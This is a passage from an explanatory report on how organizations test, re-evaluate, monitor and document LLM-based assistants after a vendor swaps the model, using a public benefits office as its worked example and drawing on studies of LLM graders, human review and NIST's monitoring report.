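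A small test set can be enough if a team only needs to detect large changes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of old and new versions. All five updates made the grading stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Averaging several scores from the same grader made the result more consistent but no more accurate, so averaging five runs usually won't correct a grader that is too lenient.

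Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new grader with about 200 calls and responding according to the kind of problem found. If all scores have moved by a similar amount, the team can adjust the pass mark. If the grader now ranks the answers differently, the team should regrade the old answers as well. If nearly every answer gets the same score, the team shouldn't use the new grader. They set their exact thresholds after seeing some of the results, but the rule then gave a sensible diagnosis for two further pairs of graders.

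The benefits office can avoid much of this trouble by replacing the product's model and the grader at different times. Otherwise it also has to regrade the old model's saved answers with the new grader.

### Fixed cases for comparison, new cases for relevance

New cases keep a suite relevant but make trends in its scores hard to interpret. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes an application whose suite grew from 59 test cases to 133 over a four-week trial. The application's success rate was at or near 100% in the early runs and mostly between 91% and 99% after the suite had grown past 100 cases. The paper plausibly attributes the decline to harder questions, but the application also changed during those weeks, and the overall rate cannot separate the two explanations. Scoring the original 59 cases separately could have distinguished them.

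The benefits office could keep its 200 cases as a fixed set and put new questions from its logs in a second set. Before a model swap, it would run the old and new models on both sets. Staff could then use the fixed set to compare this swap with earlier ones and the second set to see how well each model handles current questions. When payment rates rise in October, staff can update the expected amount without changing the question.

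A test case becomes weaker evidence once developers have used it to repair the system. If they adjust the prompt until the new model passes the eight payment cases it broke, those passes give little evidence of how the system handles other payment questions. Song recommends hiding some cases from the developers. If a developer needs to see a hidden case to find a fault, the team moves that case to the ordinary regression tests and replaces it with a new hidden one.

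Song would also add a case for every serious failure in real use and keep it unless a review finds the rule behind it no longer applies. Nobody could delete a failing case just to get a release through. This is stricter than hamel.dev's advice on retiring tests. If an expert has to grade the answers, an ever-growing suite will eventually take more time than the expert has.

### What does a rerun cost?

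Li reports that one call to a strong grader costs $0.00156, with about 600 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 30 of output. The assistant's own answers cost more because the model receives pages of guidance with each question. The estimate below assumes that an answer costs ten times as much as a grader call, that the office runs all 200 cases three times on each model, and that a caseworker costs $40 an hour.

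| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the two models | 1,200 | $19 |
| Grading by a model | 1,200 | $2 |
| Option A: caseworker grades 200 new answers once | 6 hours 40 minutes | $267 |
| Option B: caseworker reads both answers to the 32 flipped cases | 2 hours 8 minutes | $85 |

The caseworker's time costs about 13 times as much as the model fees under the first option and four times as much under the second. The wage and the price of an answer are assumptions, but the fees would have to be far higher to exceed the cost of the caseworker's time. Computer time isn't a serious obstacle either. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, each additional test took about six seconds. At that rate, 1,200 answers would take two hours.

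For agents that work through long tasks, fees can be the largest expense. With 1,200 runs, fees exceed the $267 of expert time once the average run costs more than about 22 cents, and an agent that writes and tests software for an hour can easily cost more than that. This would explain why an engineer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues found it too expensive to run a full regression test for every code change.

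These figures leave out the work of writing and revising cases. Song thinks experts' time, not engineers', usually limits how fast a team can build a suite, and suggests having a model generate variations of each case until experts are available. An expert should approve a generated case before it counts toward a release decision. Song also wants at least two experts to grade a sample independently, because persistent disagreement usually means the rule is unclear.

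### Separate gates for separate risks

The office's pass mark for payments guards against one kind of mistake. Chishti and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, propose extending this approach to a product's other main risks. The buyer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for the model in that product. It then groups its test cases by risk, runs each case several times and compares each group's results with that group's threshold. If any group falls short, the buyer holds the update while people review it, change the prompt or switch to a fallback, and then reruns the tests.

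Their example is a coding assistant that might have to pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce correctly formatted data every time and commit no security violations. For the benefits office, one group of tests could cover payments, with the existing pass mark of 36 out of 40. Another could check that the assistant never asks claimants to type their Social Security number into the chat, with no failures allowed in any run. A lower pass rate might be enough for tests of plain language.

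In a small comparison of seven Claude models, the researchers ran each prompt three to five times. The 25 prompts covered login functions, data validation and structured output, so each kind of risk had only about eight. Even if a model passed all eight, its true failure rate could be as high as 31%. They wrote the prompts around failures they expected and set the thresholds by intuition. They leave open how many runs a team needs and how to choose thresholds that catch real regressions without constant false alarms.

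Chishti and colleagues conclude that grouping tests by risk can reveal regressions that overall scores miss. The benefits office's figures show that this can happen, but the trial can't show how often, because the paper describes individual failures without giving pass rates for each group. The paper also doesn't report a case in which a gate stopped an update.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a gate that rejected two releases. In the first two runs, the application succeeded on 100% of its tasks by the main measure, but showed evidence for its claims in only half of the answers that needed it. The gate required 80%, so it rejected both versions, which would have passed without this separate requirement. It approved all 36 later runs. The study is good evidence that a separate requirement can expose a fault in a new product, but it doesn't show that the gate would catch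 a regression in a product that had been working well.

### The smallest suite worth keeping

Song's smallest useful evaluation suite covers one important decision with about 8 to 20 situations, automatic checks of the code around the model, and a repeatable test run. Records of real use should note which version of the requirements applied at the time. Song offers the number of situations as practical advice, with no experiment to support it.

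An office that can't maintain 200 test cases could keep 20 about payments, since a wrong amount does direct harm and a rule in code can check the amount. Staff would run them three times before every model swap and every October, and save the full answers with the date, the model's name and the prompt. They would need to set a pass mark in advance, such as 18 out of 20, and name one person with the authority to stop a release. If a model does any of the grading, they should also keep 20 saved answers that a caseworker has graded.

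A new model that gets a quarter of payment questions wrong, as the replacement did, has a 91% chance of scoring below 18 on a single run of 20 randomly chosen payment questions. The old model, which gets 7.5% wrong, would also score below 18 about 19% of the time. The small suite therefore detects a serious decline fairly well, but it also raises some false alarms that staff have to investigate.

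Twenty cases are too few to show that a fault is rare. If the new model passes all of them, it could still get up to 14% of payment questions wrong. The result also doesn't cover topics or languages that the suite leaves out, or a change the vendor makes the following week. The office could find such a change only through live monitoring or another run.

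## What assurance is left when the suite is no longer run?

An organization that uses an old test result as evidence about its current system has to argue that nothing important has changed since the test. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence that can be checked, that a system meets its stated requirements. It weakens as the argument that nothing has changed weakens. Human review, live monitoring and other checks can replace some of the lost evidence, but most of them find faults only after users have encountered those faults, and in experiments people often accept wrong answers from AI.

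### The March results after a change in June

Suppose the benefits office ran its 200 cases in March 2026 and the assistant passed 184, including 38 of the 40 on payments. The vendor replaced the model in June, and nobody reran the suite. In September the director asks whether the assistant still gives correct answers. To get from the March results to "yes", the office has to assume four things:

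1. Its record of the March results is accurate.
2. The graders judged those answers correctly.
3. The cases resemble what claimants ask.
4. The assistant in September behaves like the one that staff tested in March.

The new model doesn't weaken the first two assumptions or directly affect the third. But it removes the grounds for the fourth, and without that assumption the results support only a conclusion about the past. How much this matters depends on what the director wants to claim.

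| Claim in September | Support from the March results |
|---|---|
| The launch version met the office's pass marks | Full, if the office kept the records |
| The document search finds the right page for a payment question | Good, if staff tested the search separately and it works without the model |
| The assistant gives the right maximum payment | Weak, because the new model receives the same payment table but may misread it |
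| The assistant answers about 92% of questions correctly | Weak, because the figure describes the old model |
| The assistant never asks for a Social Security number | Almost none, because this depends on how the new model behaves |
| The new model is at least as good as the old one | None yet, because the March results are only half of the comparison |

The director could reasonably expect a vendor's replacement model to be better on average, since vendors usually replace a model with a better one, but not to improve every answer. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight variants of the prompt and output format. The variants matched human-assigned labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time, and none of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different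 labels from different variants.

Some of those differences were due to chance. When Yorke repeated the default variant five times, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, while the other variants each disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6%. Yorke ran the repeats five months later, so changes at the vendor may account for part of the gap. All eight variants used the same model, and replacing the model is probably a bigger change than rewording a prompt.

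The office also can't test the new model just by checking that it agrees with the old one. All eight of Yorke's variants agreed on 908 questions, but their shared answer differed from the human label on 191 of them. The human coders may have been wrong about some of those 191. Still, two models can easily share a mistake, particularly if they come from the same vendor.

### What can replace a rerun?

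If the office doesn't rerun its suite, it can look for other evidence. The delays below are rough estimates for an assistant like this one.

| Substitute | Faults it can catch | Likely delay | Who bears the harm meanwhile | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own tests | A general decline in the model | None, if the vendor tests before release | Nobody, if the vendor then holds the model back | Faults in how the model works with the office's prompt and documents |
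| Human review of every answer | Errors the reviewer recognizes | None | Nobody, for the errors caught | Believable errors and omissions |
| Human review of a sample | Common errors | Days or weeks | Claimants | Rare errors, and any that reviewers overlook |
| User feedback | Outages, refusals, odd language | Hours to months | Claimants | Wrong answers that look right |
| Live monitoring | Changes in whatever the office measures | Minutes to days | Claimants | Errors that no automatic check can recognize |
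| Comparison of versions on real users | Differences in what users do next | Weeks | Claimants who get the worse version | Rare faults, and faults in both versions |
| Incident reports | Serious harm that somebody traces to the assistant | Weeks to years | The people harmed | Small harms spread over many people |

Of the parties on this list, only the vendor can stop a bad model before it reaches any customer. But *Results-Actionability Gap* reviews earlier research in which practitioners called standard benchmarks "useless" for their own products. An outside benchmark can come closer to the office's work. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, for example, contains 459 SNAP scenarios, with scoring guides that SNAP experts validated. If the old and new models both had scores on it, the office would learn which one handles SNAP questions better in general, but not whether the new model reads the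 office's own payment table correctly.

### How well do people catch wrong answers?

Organizations rely most on human review as a substitute, and it sometimes works well. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a randomized trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing AMIE, a medical model, reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of its responses. The overseeing doctors identified hallucinations most of the time, and the doctors and the model together made fewer errors overall.

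A participant in *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of the British public sector, described a social worker who used Copilot to summarize an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and she noticed only because she read it. The participant said that if she hadn't, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

Other experiments are less encouraging. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer and its sources from an AI system called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed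 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only eight of 23 (34.8%) when at least one did. These numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to spot. But the benefits office should take the result seriously if its assistant links to official guidance, because a genuine page next to a wrong answer may make the answer more convincing.

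The physicians had also worked out their own answer before they saw the AI's, an advantage many reviewers lack. A caseworker who approves drafts all day usually reads the assistant's answer first.

Trust built up while a model works well can make people worse at catching its later errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few products in use would be wrong so often, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary practice.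 The sequence still resembles the one at the benefits office, where staff could have spent three months learning to trust a model that the vendor then replaced.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

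The experiment closest to the benefits office case is a randomized trial described by Nava, the developer of a benefits chatbot for caseworkers. In the trial, 125 caseworkers saw AI answers to hypothetical client questions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved their accuracy by 40% on average, and most on the hardest questions. That is a good reason to use such a tool, but an average gain can include cases in which the tool misled people, as happened with some of the dermatologists.

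Reviewers probably do best when they have something to compare the output with. The social worker knew the assessment, and a caseworker with the payment table open can check an amount in seconds. Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has to notice what is absent, as *For the record* points out. If the new model tells a student that students can't get SNAP and leaves out the exceptions, a busy caseworker may well let the answer through.

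Few organizations can review every output. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that drafted 7,545 notes over two months, and the physicians formally evaluated 356 (4.7%). If a fault affected one note in 1,000, seven or eight of the 7,545 would contain it, and a random sample of 356 would have only a 30% chance of including any of them.

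Some systems send only low-confidence answers to human reviewers. Yorke simulated this by flagging every label with a confidence score below 0.99. The rule flagged 36.0% of labels from the default variant but only 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step before answering, although accuracy was almost the same. Much of this difference may be due to how the scores were extracted, because the method sometimes read the score before the model had reached its final answer. An office using such a rule could see its review queue shrink after a model swap and mistake that for an improvement.

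A second language model can check far more answers than people can. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a pair of models found inconsistencies in medical guidelines that human reviewers had missed, though only when the prompt told them to look for errors. The checker also needs to be tested. According to *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026), a model that always reports an error, or never does, can get a high overall score. The remedy is to test the checker on pairs of texts that differ only in the error. The benefits office could show it the same answer with "$994" and with "$949", and count a success only if it accepts the first and rejects the second.

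The office can check its human reviewers too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests auditing officials' decisions at random, looking for approvals made too quickly for a real check, and tracking how often each official overrides the AI. A low override rate could mean that an official isn't checking carefully or that the AI is rarely wrong. To test how many errors reviewers catch, the office could mix a few answers known to be wrong into the review queue, while making sure that none reaches a claimant.

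### NIST's report on live monitoring

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report draws on three online workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and 157 from a wider NIST consortium. These figures add up to 216, though the report also gives a total of over 250.

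Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments and passages from the papers into six kinds of monitoring:

- **Functionality:** whether the system still works as intended
- **Operations:** whether the service runs consistently
- **Human factors:** how people interact with the system
- **Security:** whether it is open to attack or misuse
- **Compliance:** whether it follows laws and policies
- **Large-scale impacts:** how it affects people more widely

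The benefits office's question is about functionality. In that area, Rao and colleagues found that teams lack systematic ways to compare models, as well as baselines and thresholds that would trigger action. Teams also struggle to detect gradual decline and to track performance over long periods. They often can't check the system's answers against correct ones, because correct answers tend to be late, expensive or unavailable in live use.

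Live monitoring therefore needs some of the same resources as an evaluation suite. An office that stops testing because experts cost too much will need those experts again to judge live answers, except on questions with a fixed answer. Code could compare every maximum payment the assistant states with the official table, and it might reveal a fault on the new model's first day. Staff could also track how often the assistant refuses to answer or passes claimants to a caseworker. If refusals doubled in mid-June, staff would know that something had changed, but they would have to read conversations to find out whether claimants were worse off.

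Other problems affect every kind of monitoring. There are no trusted standards for methods and tools, developers and customers share little information, and buyers can't see inside the models. Monitoring also costs money, requires scarce experts and may expose private conversations. Human factors had the widest range of problems of any category. They also made up a larger share of workshop comments than of passages in the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

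The report lists problems without counting how many participants raised each one or measuring how often monitoring fails, and its literature review ends in June 2025. It is good evidence that practitioners run into these difficulties, but weak evidence of which ones matter most.

### Complaints, incidents and comparisons on real users

Users quickly report faults they can see, as they did when Claude and GPT-4o changed in 2025, but they can't report errors they don't recognize. A claimant who is told that the maximum payment is higher than it is may complain when the money arrives. A student who is wrongly told that students are never eligible may not apply at all, so the office won't hear about the error.

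Asking users for feedback can give a misleading picture of how well a tool works. A participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. Use of a tool can also fall, as it tended to during the 14-week pilot of the caseworkers' chatbot. Those who keep using it are probably more satisfied than those who gave up, so complaints could decline even if the answers don't improve.

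Incident reports have similar weaknesses, and they are useful only if an organization collects them. The Department of Veterans Affairs was not doing this properly for its chat tools. Rao and colleagues found no central body to receive reports about AI, and the existing public databases use different criteria. Companies have few incentives to report, and participants thought too much depended on which incidents made the news. Some harms also never look like an incident. If thousands of households each miss a small payment, no single case may seem worth reporting. Reports from elsewhere can still be valuable. If another state's office has trouble with the same model, the benefits office can turn that incident into a test case, provided somebody still runs the tests.

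Comparing versions on real users shows whether a change affects what people do. It requires many users and access to both versions, and the vendor may no longer offer both. Suppose 20% of claimants phone the office after using the old version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22% at the usual 0.05 threshold, the office would need about 6,500 claimants in each group. By then, the new version would have caused about 130 extra calls. The comparison would also miss any wrong answer that the claimant believed.

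### When is it reasonable to stop?

Rao and colleagues record "When should we stop re-evaluating models?" as one of the open questions in the literature. The question is easy to answer when a system is retired. There are also good reasons to stop running the suite while a system is in use, but each depends on conditions that somebody has to check.

Testing can be more trouble than the errors it prevents. Suppose staff at the benefits office use a model to suggest subject lines for internal emails. The writer sees each suggestion at once and can replace a bad one in seconds. Stopping tests of a tool like this is reasonable as long as the person who receives the output can judge it, can easily undo it and is the one who suffers from any mistake. These conditions can lapse without any change to the software. If staff begin to use the same model to summarize claimants' letters, its mistakes will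 affect people who never see the summaries.

A suite may also stop distinguishing good versions from bad ones. If the last five models passed every case, the suite is no help in choosing a sixth. It may still confirm a minimum standard, so staff should first plant a fault and see whether the suite detects it. If the suite misses the fault, the cases need replacing. If it detects the fault, the office can keep the tests that take little staff time and retire those that take an expert hours, provided another check covers the same risk.

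Dropping only some of the cases can distort the score. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight variants agreed, the default variant's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, even though no labels changed. An office that drops cases because models or experts disagree about the answers may report a similar improvement. It should publish the number of cases it removed along with the new score.

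The best reason to stop running a suite is that a better one has replaced it. The new suite has to cover the same risks and already be running, since a planned suite provides no evidence. Staff should run both suites on the same version of the system at least once, so that they don't mistake harder questions for a worse system. Live monitoring can also replace a suite, but only for properties it can measure, and only if the office can accept finding faults after claimants have encountered them.

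A lack of staff or money may force an office to stop running the suite, but it doesn't make the remaining evidence any stronger. Such an office can still run the small suite of 20 payment cases.

### What to record and disclose

Official guidance doesn't settle how much testing is enough. Yorke examined 37 current documents, 19 from British public bodies and 18 from EU institutions. Both sets call for testing before use, monitoring, retesting after changes and human review where the stakes are high, but they leave organizations to make important choices about measures and pass marks. One British framework describes reviewers finding more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, but only as an illustration. An organization that stops testing therefore has to supply its own justification.

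Yorke proposes a short assurance record that covers the intended use, the tested version, the test set and its exclusions, the results, the rule for human review, the person responsible and what remains untested. No study has yet shown that such records improve decisions. For a suite that no longer runs, it makes sense to add the changes since the last test and the reason for stopping.

| Item | The benefits office's entry in September 2026 |
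|---|---|
| Use, and harm from errors | Answers claimants' questions; a wrong answer can cost a household money for food |
| Last tested version | March 2026, with the model's name and copies of the prompt, search settings and documents |
| Test set | 200 cases written by staff, all in English |
| Results | 184 of 200 passed; 38 of 40 on payments |
| Changes since then | The vendor replaced the model in June |
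| Untested | Every kind of answer from the new model |
| Remaining checks | Automatic comparison of payment amounts with the official table; a caseworker reads 50 conversations a week |
| Reason for stopping | No staff time |
| Restart the tests if | The automatic check finds a wrong amount, or the vendor changes the model again |
| Responsible | Head of digital services |

None of the good reasons for stopping applies here. Mistakes can be serious, claimants can't easily recognize them, and no better suite has replaced this one. The condition for restarting is also hard to defend, because the June change would already have met it.

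The office should keep the full answers as well as the record, preferably in more than one place. Yorke tested 17 variants but lost the raw outputs when a cloud environment was deleted. Labels and scores survived for only eight, and nobody can check them against the original answers.

Claimants and the staff who review answers should know about the gap too. They may not learn of it from public registers, because the British government's template for describing algorithms lets public bodies leave out the model's details for some off-the-shelf products. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a test took place before or after a model swap. The office could put a notice beside the chat window: "We last tested this assistant in March 2026. Its language model changed in June. Please check payment amounts in the official table." The notice is honest and may prevent some mistakes, but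 it leaves the checking to people who used the assistant because they didn't know the answer.
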